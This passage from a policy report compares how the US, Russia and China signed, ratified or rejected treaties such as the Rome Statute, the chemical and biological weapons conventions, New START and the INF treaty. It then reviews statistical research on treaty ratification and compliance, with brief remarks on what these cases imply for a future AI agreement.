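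### Signing the Rome Statute and taking it back

In July 1998, 120 countries voted for the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), and seven voted against it, including the United States, China and Israel. The ICC tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and, since 2018, aggression in some cases. The United States objected mainly to the court's jurisdiction. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) explains that the court can prosecute nationals of its member states for crimes committed anywhere, and people of any nationality for crimes committed on a member's territory. American soldiers could therefore face charges over their conduct in a member state even though the United States had never joined.

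Clinton authorized the US signature of the Rome Statute on December 31, 2000, the last day states could sign. He said the treaty had significant flaws and he would not send it to the Senate until the court had met American concerns. He hoped the United States would have more influence over how the court developed as a signatory. The Senate would probably have rejected the treaty, but Clinton was not seeking its consent when he signed.

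On May 6, 2002, President George W. Bush's administration wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party to the Rome Statute. The letter, signed by State Department official John Bolton, ended the country's interim duty as a signatory not to undermine the treaty. The statute needed ratification by any 60 states to take effect. It had passed that number in April, so the International Criminal Court was due to open on July 1 regardless of the US decision.

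The same administration opposed the CTBT but left the American signature in place. The treaty was not about to take effect, and the United States was already doing what the treaty required.

### The campaign against surrendering Americans

Congress passed the American Service-Members' Protection Act in August 2002. It forbade most American cooperation with the court and restricted American participation in UN peacekeeping unless troops were protected from prosecution. It also cut off military aid to most countries that joined the court, with exceptions for NATO members and other close allies. One clause authorized the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans detained by the court, so critics called the law the "Hague Invasion Act". Another clause let the United States help international efforts to bring foreigners accused of atrocities to justice.

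The United States used aid to press other countries to promise not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. Article 98 of the Rome Statute bars the court from requesting a surrender that would make a state break certain agreements with another country. Negotiators mainly had in mind existing agreements on troops stationed abroad, and many European lawyers thought the new American agreements went far beyond this because they usually covered all US citizens. The United States still obtained more than one hundred of them, which it treated as executive agreements and did not send to the Senate. In July 2003 it suspended military aid to 35 countries that had not signed one, and a 2004 law put some economic aid at risk as well.

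Many governments still refused, including most of the European Union. The political scientist Judith Kelley later used their refusals to study whether states honor treaties they have joined. Because of the aid cuts, the Pentagon also lost training programs in countries where it wanted influence. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's secretary of state from 2005, said cutting off security aid to such partners was like "shooting ourselves in the foot". Bush waived many of the restrictions, and Congress had repealed the ban on military aid by 2008.

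### From cooperation to sanctions

American policy had softened by then. In March 2005 the United States abstained and let the UN Security Council refer the atrocities in Darfur to the ICC, although Sudan had not joined the court. Bellinger, who was the State Department's legal adviser at the time, writes in *The ICC Has Real Flaws* (2026) that Bush cared more about the killings in Sudan than about hypothetical cases against American soldiers. The Obama administration increased cooperation without trying to join. In 2022 the Senate passed a resolution endorsing an investigation of Russian war crimes in Ukraine. Marco Rubio, then a senator, cosponsored it, even though the investigation relied on the same territorial jurisdiction that Washington rejected for Americans.

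The first Trump administration imposed sanctions on the prosecutor in 2020, after the court's judges authorized an inquiry that covered American conduct in Afghanistan. Biden lifted them in April 2021. A new prosecutor then set aside the part of the inquiry concerning Americans, and the court has never charged an American. In November 2024, its judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Israel is not a member of the court, but the court has accepted Palestine as a member. Trump signed a new sanctions order in February 2025 and used it to sanction the prosecutor and then a series of judges.

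Rubio, by now secretary of state, announced a campaign in July 2026 to dismantle the court. Only its members can dissolve it, as JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) points out, but the United States can make it very hard to run. On October 9 it sanctioned the whole court. The sanctions block the court's assets in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with it, which cuts it off from US banks, technology companies and dollar payments. A license lets essential transactions continue for 180 days. The State Department said this would give member states time to show progress on American concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).

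The license expires in April 2027. Washington wants the court to give up jurisdiction over nationals of non-member states, but most amendments to the Rome Statute take effect only after seven-eighths of the members ratify them, so a formal change by that date is practically impossible. Members met in The Hague on November 30, 2026, after the sanctions forced them to move the meeting from New York. Some favored concessions and others wanted to resist, according to ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026). Seven countries had announced their withdrawal in the previous year, and one, Chad, cited the United States in its decision. Three of the court's judges are suing in the United States to overturn the sanctions on them.

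Rubio argues that Americans never consented to the court's authority. Just Security's *In Context* (2026), a reply by international lawyers, says that any country may try foreigners for crimes committed on its soil, and that the ICC exercises this power for its members. It adds that the court must defer to genuine investigations by national authorities. The reply is persuasive about where the court's authority comes from. But the ICC's judges decide whether a national investigation was genuine, and American governments of both parties have been unwilling to accept that. Washington can also negotiate with a foreign government that is holding an American soldier, but it has much less influence over an independent court.

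### Russia and China outside the court

Russia signed the Rome Statute in September 2000 but never ratified it. In a report published on November 14, 2016, the ICC prosecutor's office treated Russia's seizure of Crimea as an armed conflict with Ukraine and an occupation. Two days later Putin ordered Russia's signature withdrawn. As in the American case, the signature lasted until the court's work threatened to affect the signatory.

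The court could still prosecute Russians after Russia withdrew its signature, because Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian territory. In March 2023 the court issued an arrest warrant for Putin over the removal of Ukrainian children to Russia. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, responded by suggesting a missile strike on the court. The court has no police force and depends on its members to make arrests. When Putin visited Mongolia, a member, in September 2024, its government did not detain him.

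China never signed the Rome Statute. Its delegation said in 1998 that the court should not try nationals of states that had not consented, and it objected to the prosecutor's power to open cases without a request from a government. It also opposed covering crimes committed in internal conflicts or in peacetime. So far, staying out has largely protected Chinese officials. In 2020 the prosecutor declined to open an investigation into the treatment of Uyghurs because most of the alleged crimes had taken place inside China. China has been more consistent than the United States and Russia, which signed the treaty without accepting its central feature. In May 2026 Trump reportedly asked President Xi Jinping about joining with Russia and China against the court (Just Security, *Why the Trump Administration is Pushing States to Quit the ICC*).

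### Why the outcomes differed

| | Test ban | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | A rival can answer a test with one of its own | Other states cannot answer a refusal to join in kind |
| Monitoring | Mostly remote sensors, which expose few other secrets | Investigators need witnesses, records and sometimes intelligence files |
| Outside control | The organization gathers and shares data but cannot punish anyone | Judges can order the arrest of a state's soldiers and leaders |
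| American conduct at signature | Testing had stopped four years earlier | Military operations abroad continued |

Since the two treaties differ on all four points, comparing them cannot show which matters most. Changes within each case are more informative. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban in 2023 and has not openly tested since, so its formal legal status seems to matter less than its expectation of what the United States would do. This is good evidence that reciprocity sustains restraint, but reciprocity can also end restraint if a government believes its rivals are cheating, which is how Trump justified his October 2025 order. The test ban therefore depends on monitoring that is good enough to answer such accusations, and current monitoring may not be good enough for very small explosions.

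American policy toward the ICC has changed several times since 2002, although the country's legal position has not. It became more hostile when the court examined the conduct of Americans or Israelis, and more cooperative when the court pursued Sudanese or Russian officials. This suggests that the main obstacle to joining is the prospect of foreign judges ruling on the United States and its allies. Prior restraint explains less here, because American law already prohibits the crimes that the court tries. Membership would require little change in the law, but it would let outsiders decide whether Americans had broken it.

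The rules for entry into force widened the difference. The CTBT could not take effect without the United States, so American leaders could ignore it without much risk. The Rome Statute took effect without the United States and created a court that claimed authority over some American conduct. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same choice. If they required both the United States and China to ratify, either country could delay the treaty indefinitely. If they did not, the treaty might create an institution with authority over some of American and Chinese companies' activities abroad, and one or both governments might try to disable it.

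## Arms treaties that the major powers did ratify

The Chemical Weapons Convention, like the Rome Statute, could take effect without the United States, but the Senate approved it anyway in April 1997. The president, Republican leader and committee chairman were the same two and a half years later, when the Senate rejected the test ban. The Senate also approved the Biological Weapons Convention in 1974, a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988 and New START in 2010. Moscow ratified all four, and China joined the chemical and biological conventions, the only two open to it. These successes help test explanations for the failures, because a feature that failed and successful treaties share can't by itself explain why some failed.

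### The Senate vote on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. George H. W. Bush's administration signed it in January 1993. The Senate planned to vote on it in September 1996 but did not do so after Bob Dole, then the Republican candidate for president, came out against the treaty. That October, Hungary became the 65th country to ratify, which set the treaty to take effect on April 29, 1997.

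Staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention would have hurt American companies, because members must restrict their trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The United States had wanted this rule to pressure hostile states. The White House's *Industry, business support CWC*, a fact sheet from the ratification campaign, cites an industry estimate that not ratifying would put $500 million to $600 million of trade a year at risk. But the chemical industry exported more than $60 billion a year, so trade alone probably doesn't explain its support for the treaty.

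Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, gave other reasons at a hearing printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). He said the companies did not make chemical weapons, but others could turn their products into weapons. The companies had worked on the treaty for almost 20 years, helped write its inspection rules and tested the procedures in advance. Their first priority was protecting trade secrets.

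Helms, who chaired the committee, had opened the hearing by objecting that Webber's association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld's argument that regulation shields big companies from competition because they cope with it more easily than small ones. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat, put the number at about 2,000 companies, 90 percent of which would only have to fill in a short form. Biden was more convincing on who would face inspections, since the rules exempt small producers and most firms that only use common chemicals. He pointed out that one witness who opposed the treaty, the owner of a pipe company, would not be inspected. Rumsfeld's argument is still a reason for caution about industry support, which may come mainly from the firms best able to bear the costs.

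In April 1997 President Clinton also agreed to merge two foreign policy agencies into the State Department, which Helms had long demanded. Helms let the treaty go to the floor but continued to oppose it. Clinton promised Trent Lott, the Republican leader, that the United States would leave the treaty if other countries used its provisions on sharing technology to spread chemical weapons. Dole changed his mind and endorsed the treaty the day before the vote. On April 24 the Senate approved it 74 to 26, with 29 of the 55 Republicans in favor, and the United States ratified it the next day.

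### The 28 conditions

The convention forbids reservations to its articles, so the Senate imposed conditions on the president instead. Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, wrote that they covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern". Many only require reports or briefings. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* describes all 28, including these:

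| Condition | What the Senate required |
|---|---|
| 10 | Four briefings a year on other countries' compliance, and an annual report |
| 11 | Equipment and training for American forces to fight in contaminated areas |
| 13 | Action against serious violators, and consultation with the Senate on staying in the treaty if a violation lasts more than a year |
| 18 | Analysis in American laboratories of any samples that inspectors take in the United States |
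| 22 | A cap of $25 million, adjusted for inflation, on the regular annual contribution to the inspecting organization |
| 26 | Freedom to use riot control agents such as tear gas in some peacekeeping operations |
| 28 | A search warrant if the owner of a site refuses to admit inspectors |

Senators removed five conditions that would have kept Clinton from ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, including a demand that Russia ratify first. The remaining conditions gave wavering senators a reason to vote yes without releasing the United States from its main duty, to destroy its chemical weapons. The American conditions on the ICCPR, by contrast, removed almost every duty that would have changed American law.

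### Inspections and the American limits on them

The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects sites that members declare. The rules are strictest for weapons agents and their immediate ingredients, and looser for chemicals with wide commercial uses. A company can negotiate in advance what inspectors may see at its plant.

Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, though it can negotiate which rooms and records the inspectors see. The OPCW's executive council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

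At the 1997 hearing, Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory described a mock inspection at a rocket propellant plant. Samples taken outside the building revealed the propellant's ingredients and details of how the plant made it, all of which were classified. A Commerce Department official answered that American escorts would control how inspectors used their equipment. Bailey replied that an inspector could take a sample secretly and analyze it elsewhere. The exchange is an example of the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

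The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 limits inspections in the United States. An FBI agent accompanies almost every inspection team, and no sample may leave the country for analysis. Inspectors may not see research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it. If an owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The president may also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

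The warrant rule is compatible with the convention, which allows for constitutional limits on searches. The presidential veto is harder to defend, because a president who used it to stop a challenge inspection would probably violate the convention. American law therefore contains, in effect, a reservation that the convention forbids. The law also strengthens the convention by making it illegal to obstruct an authorized inspection and a federal crime to possess chemical weapons, so the convention is enforceable at home in a way that the ICCPR is not.

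No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to decide whether to refuse one. The OPCW still maintains the capacity to conduct one and reported to members on its preparations in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

### What the chemical treaty changed

The United States had already decided to give up most of its chemical weapons before the treaty. Tucker notes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that Congress ordered the destruction of the main American stockpile in 1985. The treaty added a deadline and outside inspectors. The United States missed the final deadline of April 2012, which Koplow treats as a violation in *Train Wreck* (2012), and finished in July 2023. The delay came largely from cost and local opposition to burning the weapons, and there is little sign that Washington wanted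 to keep them.

China's legislature approved ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, but the government did not complete it until April 25, 1997, the same day the United States ratified. The timing suggests that Beijing was watching the Senate. The treaty required China to give up fairly little, since it declared no stockpile, and brought a clear benefit, since it obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

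Russia had the most chemical weapons to destroy, about 40,000 tons, and worried about the expense. It ratified in November 1997 and finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, with American and European aid. But it evidently kept some undeclared nerve agent. After an attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the State Department (2018) certified that Russia was violating the convention. In a statement to the OPCW's executive council, the United States (2025) also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine. Russia denies both charges. Inspectors could confirm that Russia destroyed its declared weapons but had no reliable way to find a small hidden supply.

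### New START and the price of 71 votes

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. The treaty limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026).

The US Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, on December 22, 2010, by 71 votes to 26. Approval required two-thirds of the 97 senators voting, or 65 votes. Democrats and their allies supplied 58, so the treaty needed at least seven Republican votes, and it received 13.

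Obama spent months in 2010 bargaining for Republican votes for New START. His administration planned to spend more than $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons, including about $4 billion that it added in November. The directors of the three weapons laboratories welcomed the plan, though they had been much more guarded about the test ban in 1999. Obama also wrote to senators that he would go ahead with missile defenses in Europe. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who led the bargaining for the Republicans, voted against the treaty anyway, but several colleagues who had asked for the same spending voted for it.

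Not all of the promises lasted. Congress approved less money than planned after it capped federal spending in 2011, and in 2013 Obama canceled the final stage of the European missile defense plan. A senator who trades a vote for a promise has little power to enforce it, which may make the next such bargain harder to reach.

### How the two sides counted warheads

New START allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year and required an exchange of data every six months (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, and each government notified the other when it moved one between bases. The governments could check much of this by satellite.

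Inspectors visiting a missile base received a list of its missiles and the number of warheads on each. They picked one missile, and the hosts opened its nose with the warheads covered. The inspectors could count the covered objects and check the number against the list, but they could not see how the warheads were built. The hosts did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, so they ran a real risk of being caught if they gave false figures. The treaty did not limit stored warheads or short-range nuclear weapons, which are much harder to count.

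### Suspension and expiry

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms talks. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded in kind to the suspension by withholding its own data.

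New START's limits seem to have held fairly well without inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a US government finding that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. Inspections might have shown whether it did.

New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Russia then said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did, according to Wolf (2026) of Fox News. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, said he knew of no arrangement to keep observing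 them, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026).

The Trump administration wants a new agreement that includes China, which has refused to join such talks while its arsenal is so much smaller. DiNanno (2026), the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Senate that agreements without verification and enforcement offer only "the illusion of security". In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce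 nuclear risks. This statement of principle does not limit any country's weapons.

### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, partly because American officials doubted their military value. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans developing, making and stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously, and the United States and the Soviet Union both ratified it in March 1975.

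The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases. The full program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. The United States raised suspicions the next year but could not force an inspection, and Western governments learned the scale of the program only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

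Governments began negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American drug companies had worried about losing trade secrets, and officials wanted to protect research on defenses against biological attack. The administration also argued that inspections would not catch cheaters, because a small laboratory can make either vaccines or weapons. The treaty still has no inspectors. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the State Department's latest compliance review again raised concerns about research in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

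### Leaving a ratified treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Senate approved it 93 to 5. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory in each country until 2001.

In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it, and the treaty's inspections had already ended. In February 2019 Trump gave six months' notice of withdrawal, without a Senate vote. Besides the Russian violation, American officials cited China, which was not bound by the treaty and had built many missiles in the banned range. The treaty ended that August, and the United States tested a missile of the banned type 16 days later.

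The withdrawal was lawful. Most such treaties let a member leave, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) found that the arms and environmental treaties it surveyed cover how one state may withdraw in more detail than when the whole agreement should end. The missile treaty still lasted 31 years and removed a whole class of missiles for most of that time.

### What the ratified treaties have in common

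| Treaty | Was a rival bound too? | Could others check compliance? | Affected industry or laboratories | Concessions to senators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes for large stocks, poorly for small ones | Chemical companies campaigned for it | Agency merger, 28 conditions |
| New START | Yes | Yes, until inspections stopped | Weapons laboratories backed it | Weapons spending, missile defense |
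| Biological weapons | Yes, on paper | No | Little involvement before ratification | Few |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Russia yes, China no | Yes, with inspections until 2001 | Not a major factor | Mainly a condition on how presidents may interpret it |
| Test ban (rejected) | Yes, if it took effect | Yes, except very small explosions | Laboratory directors were cautious | Money for maintaining weapons without tests |

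A few cases can disprove a claim that some condition is always necessary or always sufficient for ratification. The Senate approved the biological treaty even though no one can verify compliance with it. The missile treaty passed without a campaign by an affected industry, so such a campaign isn't always necessary either. Concessions aren't always sufficient, since Clinton's administration offered about $4.5 billion a year for the weapons laboratories and still lost the vote on the test ban.

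In all four ratified treaties, the main rival accepted the same limits, which fits the idea that senators insist on shared limits. But the rejected test ban would have bound Russia and China too, so shared limits can't be enough to secure ratification. The United States also gave up biological weapons, and began to give up chemical ones, without waiting for its rivals, though neither was of much military use to a country with nuclear weapons.

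There is better evidence that compliance depends on verification than that ratification does. The Soviet Union destroyed the missiles that inspectors could count while still expanding a biological weapons program that no one could inspect. The same government did both, so its general attitude toward treaties can't explain the difference. The military value of each weapon might explain it, as might the change in Soviet policy under Gorbachev, who signed the missile treaty but also let the biological work continue.

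The evidence that industry support helps ratification is weaker. Chemical companies helped write the inspection rules and the Senate accepted them, whereas drug companies resisted inspections and the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol. But biological research is also harder to inspect, so the protocol might have failed even with the companies' support. The chemical treaty also differed from the test ban in more than industry support. It had a deadline and a trade penalty for staying out, and the Senate spent months negotiating over it, compared with less than two weeks on the test ban. Clinton's impeachment, which came between the two votes, also damaged his relations with Republican senators.

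Chemical companies could support a ban on chemical weapons because they didn't sell any. AI companies would have more to lose from an agreement that limited the models they sell.

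## Statistical studies and survey experiments on signing, ratifying and complying

Arms treaties differ in many ways, so comparing a handful of them can't isolate a single cause. Researchers try to separate the causes statistically, using data on more than 150 countries. In survey experiments, they give randomly chosen groups of people different versions of a story about a treaty and compare their answers. Most of the statistics concern rights treaties, which any country can join, while only a few countries have a nuclear arsenal to limit.

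### Which governments ratify

*Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (Hathaway 2007) examined whether a bad human rights record makes a government less likely to ratify. The study covered more than 160 countries and used a hazard model, which estimates what raises or lowers the chance that a country that has not yet ratified will do so at any given time. For the torture convention, the data included 105 ratifications between 1984 and 2003.

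In the most democratic countries, each one-point increase in torture, on a three-point scale, was associated with a roughly 30 percent lower chance of ratifying. In the least democratic countries, the chance was about 40 percent higher, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. Hathaway argues that courts and legislatures may force a democratic government to keep its promise, so a democracy that would have to change a lot hesitates to join, while a dictatorship expects no such pressure.

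The study's main weakness is that the link between torture and ratification was statistically significant only at the very top of the democracy scale. Some measures were also crude. For the women's convention, Hathaway used the gap between men's and women's literacy as a measure of women's rights in general.

Hathaway found that governments that had held power for less than ten years were more than twice as likely to ratify the torture convention as older ones. This gives some support to Moravcsik's theory that new democracies want to bind their successors, but the measure also counted new dictatorships. Hathaway thought new governments of both kinds wanted to distance themselves from their predecessors and attract aid and investment.

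Nielsen and Simmons tested whether countries are rewarded for ratifying human rights treaties. They examined the ICCPR, the torture convention and the optional procedure under each that lets individuals complain. They compared the years around each ratification with similar periods in countries that had not ratified, controlling for how each government treated people. After ratifying the ICCPR, a country received an estimated $1.25 more aid per person over six years from a given donor, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nielsen and Simmons reran the aid analysis in 448 ways, and only 16 showed a reward, about as many as chance could produce.

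Trade agreements were a partial exception. Ratifying the ICCPR raised the chance of a new trade agreement with a given partner by 2.5 percentage points over six years, and accepting individual complaints under the torture convention raised it by 2.6 points. But trade did not detectably increase, so these rewards were small at best. Officials in Norway and Germany, two donors that care about these treaties, said that aid did not depend on ratification.

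Nielsen and Simmons looked for rewards around ratification, so they could have missed rewards for signing. China, for example, gained most from the ICCPR in the spring of 1998, when it had only announced that it would sign. Nielsen and Simmons's results are good evidence against the idea that governments ratify for money, but much weaker evidence about why a government would sign without ratifying.

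### Diplomats' attachment to a text

Some of the pressure to sign may come from the negotiators. In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz argued that diplomats who spend months drafting a treaty want something to show for it and feel they owe their counterparts support for the compromise. They studied 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 and used the size of a country's delegation to measure its involvement.

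Data on the size of countries' delegations to the negotiations were available for 13 prominent treaties. Each extra delegate made a country between 1.5 and 5.3 percent more likely to sign, depending on the other variables in the model. Delegation size had no reliable effect on ratification. This makes sense if diplomats can influence their foreign ministry but have little influence over a legislature. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the number of signatories to a convention against terrorist financing rose from 42 to 131 within three months, but many were slow to ratify.

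The direction of cause is uncertain, because a government that already wants a treaty will probably send more people to negotiate it. Elsig and Milewicz controlled for countries' wealth and considered their power, but did not measure how much each country wanted a particular treaty. Their anecdotes are also ambiguous. A Brazilian negotiator of a treaty on genetically modified organisms was happy with an article that matched Brazil's instructions almost word for word, but the delegation had hesitated to propose that wording, so it was evidently pleased with the outcome rather than proud of having written it.

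In the same data, countries were 18 to 19 percent more likely to ratify a security treaty than a human rights treaty, and the gap for signature was larger. The security category also includes treaties on crime and diplomatic relations, but the result matches the faster American ratification of weapons treaties.

### Signatures that persuade other countries

Legislators may also learn from who else has signed a treaty. *Signaling by Signature* (Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward, 2016) models legislators who do not know how serious a problem is. If several well-informed governments publicly sign a treaty about it, the legislators may conclude that the problem matters and vote to ratify. In the paper's test on 126 environmental agreements, countries were more likely to ratify when the signatories included states with a lot of general knowledge or expertise on the subject.

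But well-informed governments may choose better treaties, which others would have ratified anyway. The Senate's vote on the test ban is also a counterexample. Britain and France, both nuclear powers, had ratified the treaty in 1998. Their leaders and Germany's publicly urged the Senate to approve it days before the Senate voted no. Senators who think their own government knows more than its allies have little reason to follow them. This might limit the effect on AI agreements too, since the United States and China probably know more about the most capable models than any other signatory would.

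### Who attaches reservations

Eric Neumayer's *Qualified Ratification* (2007) examined which states attach reservations, understandings and declarations to the main UN rights treaties. Liberal democracies generally attached more than other states. Neumayer interpreted this as a sign that democracies take the obligations seriously enough to exclude the ones they don't intend to meet. But a count gives a minor clarification the same weight as a reservation that preserves the juvenile death penalty.

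For *Reserving Rights* (2020), Kelebogile Zvobgo, Wayne Sandholtz and Suzie Mulesky recorded reservations to each paragraph of ten rights treaties and rated how demanding each paragraph was. States were more likely to reserve against strong, precise provisions that required action at home. The type of government mattered less than earlier research had suggested.

The American conditions on the ICCPR fit both studies. The United States is a democracy with strong courts, and it reserved against specific rules that would have changed its law, such as the ban on executing juvenile offenders. Neither study can show what a state would have done if the treaty had forbidden reservations. It might have accepted the rule it objected to, stayed out of the treaty, or written the exception into domestic law, as Congress did with chemical weapons inspections.

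### A worked example of the selection effect

It is harder to tell whether a treaty changes what a state does. Because states choose whether to join, comparing members with non-members can overstate or understate the treaty's effect.

The table uses invented numbers to show two cases, each with 100 countries, half with governments that mostly respect rights and half with repressive ones. On a scale from 0 (no abuse) to 10 (extreme abuse), the first group averages 2 and the second averages 6 when no treaty affects them. In the first case, the treaty has no effect, and the governments that join are mostly ones that respect rights. In the second, the treaty lowers abuse by one point in every country that joins, but most of those countries have repressive governments looking for respectability.

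| | Treaty that does nothing | Treaty that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Who ratifies | 40 well-behaved, 10 repressive | 15 well-behaved, 35 repressive |
| Average abuse among ratifiers | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Average abuse among the other 50 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| What the comparison suggests | Treaty cuts abuse by 2.4 points | Treaty adds 0.6 points of abuse |
| True effect | None | Cuts abuse by 1 point |

In the second case, comparing countries of the same type would give the right answer. Well-behaved countries average 1 if they ratify and 2 if they don't, and repressive ones average 5 if they ratify and 6 if they don't. But researchers can't observe a government's intentions, so they can only match countries on things such as income, past abuse and political institutions.

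Comparing each country before and after it ratifies doesn't fully solve the problem either. If a new government ends torture and ratifies the torture convention in the same year, the improvement will look like an effect of the treaty. Some researchers therefore use an instrument, something that affects whether a state joins a treaty but has no other connection with how the state behaves. Good instruments are rare, and the second condition is hard to prove.

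Selection can also be hard to see in raw figures. Hathaway, in *The Cost of Commitment*, reported that about 40 percent of the countries with the most recorded torture had ratified the torture convention, roughly the same share as among countries with no recorded torture. The 2007 results suggest that a bad record discouraged democracies but not dictatorships from joining, so a figure for all countries combines two different patterns.

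### Whether a signature alone changes anything

Most researchers measure a treaty's effects from ratification. Comstock instead tested the effect of signing the ICCPR and the women's convention. Signature was a significant predictor of better human rights only in countries where legislatures make ratification difficult.

In *Committed to Rights*, the 2021 book that contains this analysis, Comstock argues that the difference is one of timing. Where a legislature must approve a treaty, a government's conduct starts to change at signature rather than at ratification. A president who supports the treaty can start changing policy at once, while the vote may be years away. If that is right, studies that compare conduct before and after ratification underestimate the treaty's effect, because they count some of the improvement as having come before the treaty.

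The selection problem applies here too, since a president who signs a rights treaty may already have been planning the reforms. In later work on the women's convention, Comstock tried to address this with instrumental variables, including whether a country has a common-law legal system and how many of its neighbors had joined the ICCPR. The data covered at least 155 countries up to 2010 and included 406 country-years in which a country had signed but not ratified.

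Comstock estimated that signing raised a country's score by about 42 points on a 100-point World Bank index of women's legal and economic equality. The average score was 59, so signing alone would take an average country to full legal equality, which is too large an effect to be believable. The estimate was also significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and signing appeared to reduce women's political rights. One of the instruments, a country's legal tradition, may be at fault because it could affect women's property and employment rights directly. Signing plausibly helps in some countries, but these figures don't show how much.

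A state may also change its policy between signature and ratification to help persuade the other side to ratify. *Before Ratification* found that developing countries adopted emission standards for cars after signing trade agreements with richer countries but before ratifying them. The paper argues that the new standards won over groups in the richer country that could have blocked its ratification. This reason applies only when the signatory badly wants the treaty to take effect, which is often the case with trade and can be with arms control, but rarely is with human rights.

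### Whether ratifying changes conduct

In 1999 Linda Camp Keith published a study which found that ratifying the ICCPR had no effect on conduct. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, then examined a wider range of treaties, with data on 166 countries from 1960 to 1999. For torture and fair trials, Hathaway's team converted the State Department's annual human rights reports into scores, and for civil liberties they used ratings from Freedom House, an American research organization. Lower scores are better in every row of this table:

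| Treaty and measure | Ratifiers | Non-ratifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Torture convention: torture (1 to 5) | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| ICCPR: unfair trials (1 to 4) | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| ICCPR: limits on civil liberties (1 to 7) | 3.77 | 4.66 |
| Inter-American torture convention: torture (1 to 5) | 3.26 | 2.96 |
| African Charter on Human Rights: torture (1 to 5) | 2.99 | 2.65 |

Ratifiers of the UN treaties had somewhat better records, but ratifiers of several regional treaties had worse records than their neighbors. After controlling for other influences on conduct, Hathaway found that ratification was often associated with worse practices, possibly because joining earns a government praise that reduces pressure for real change.

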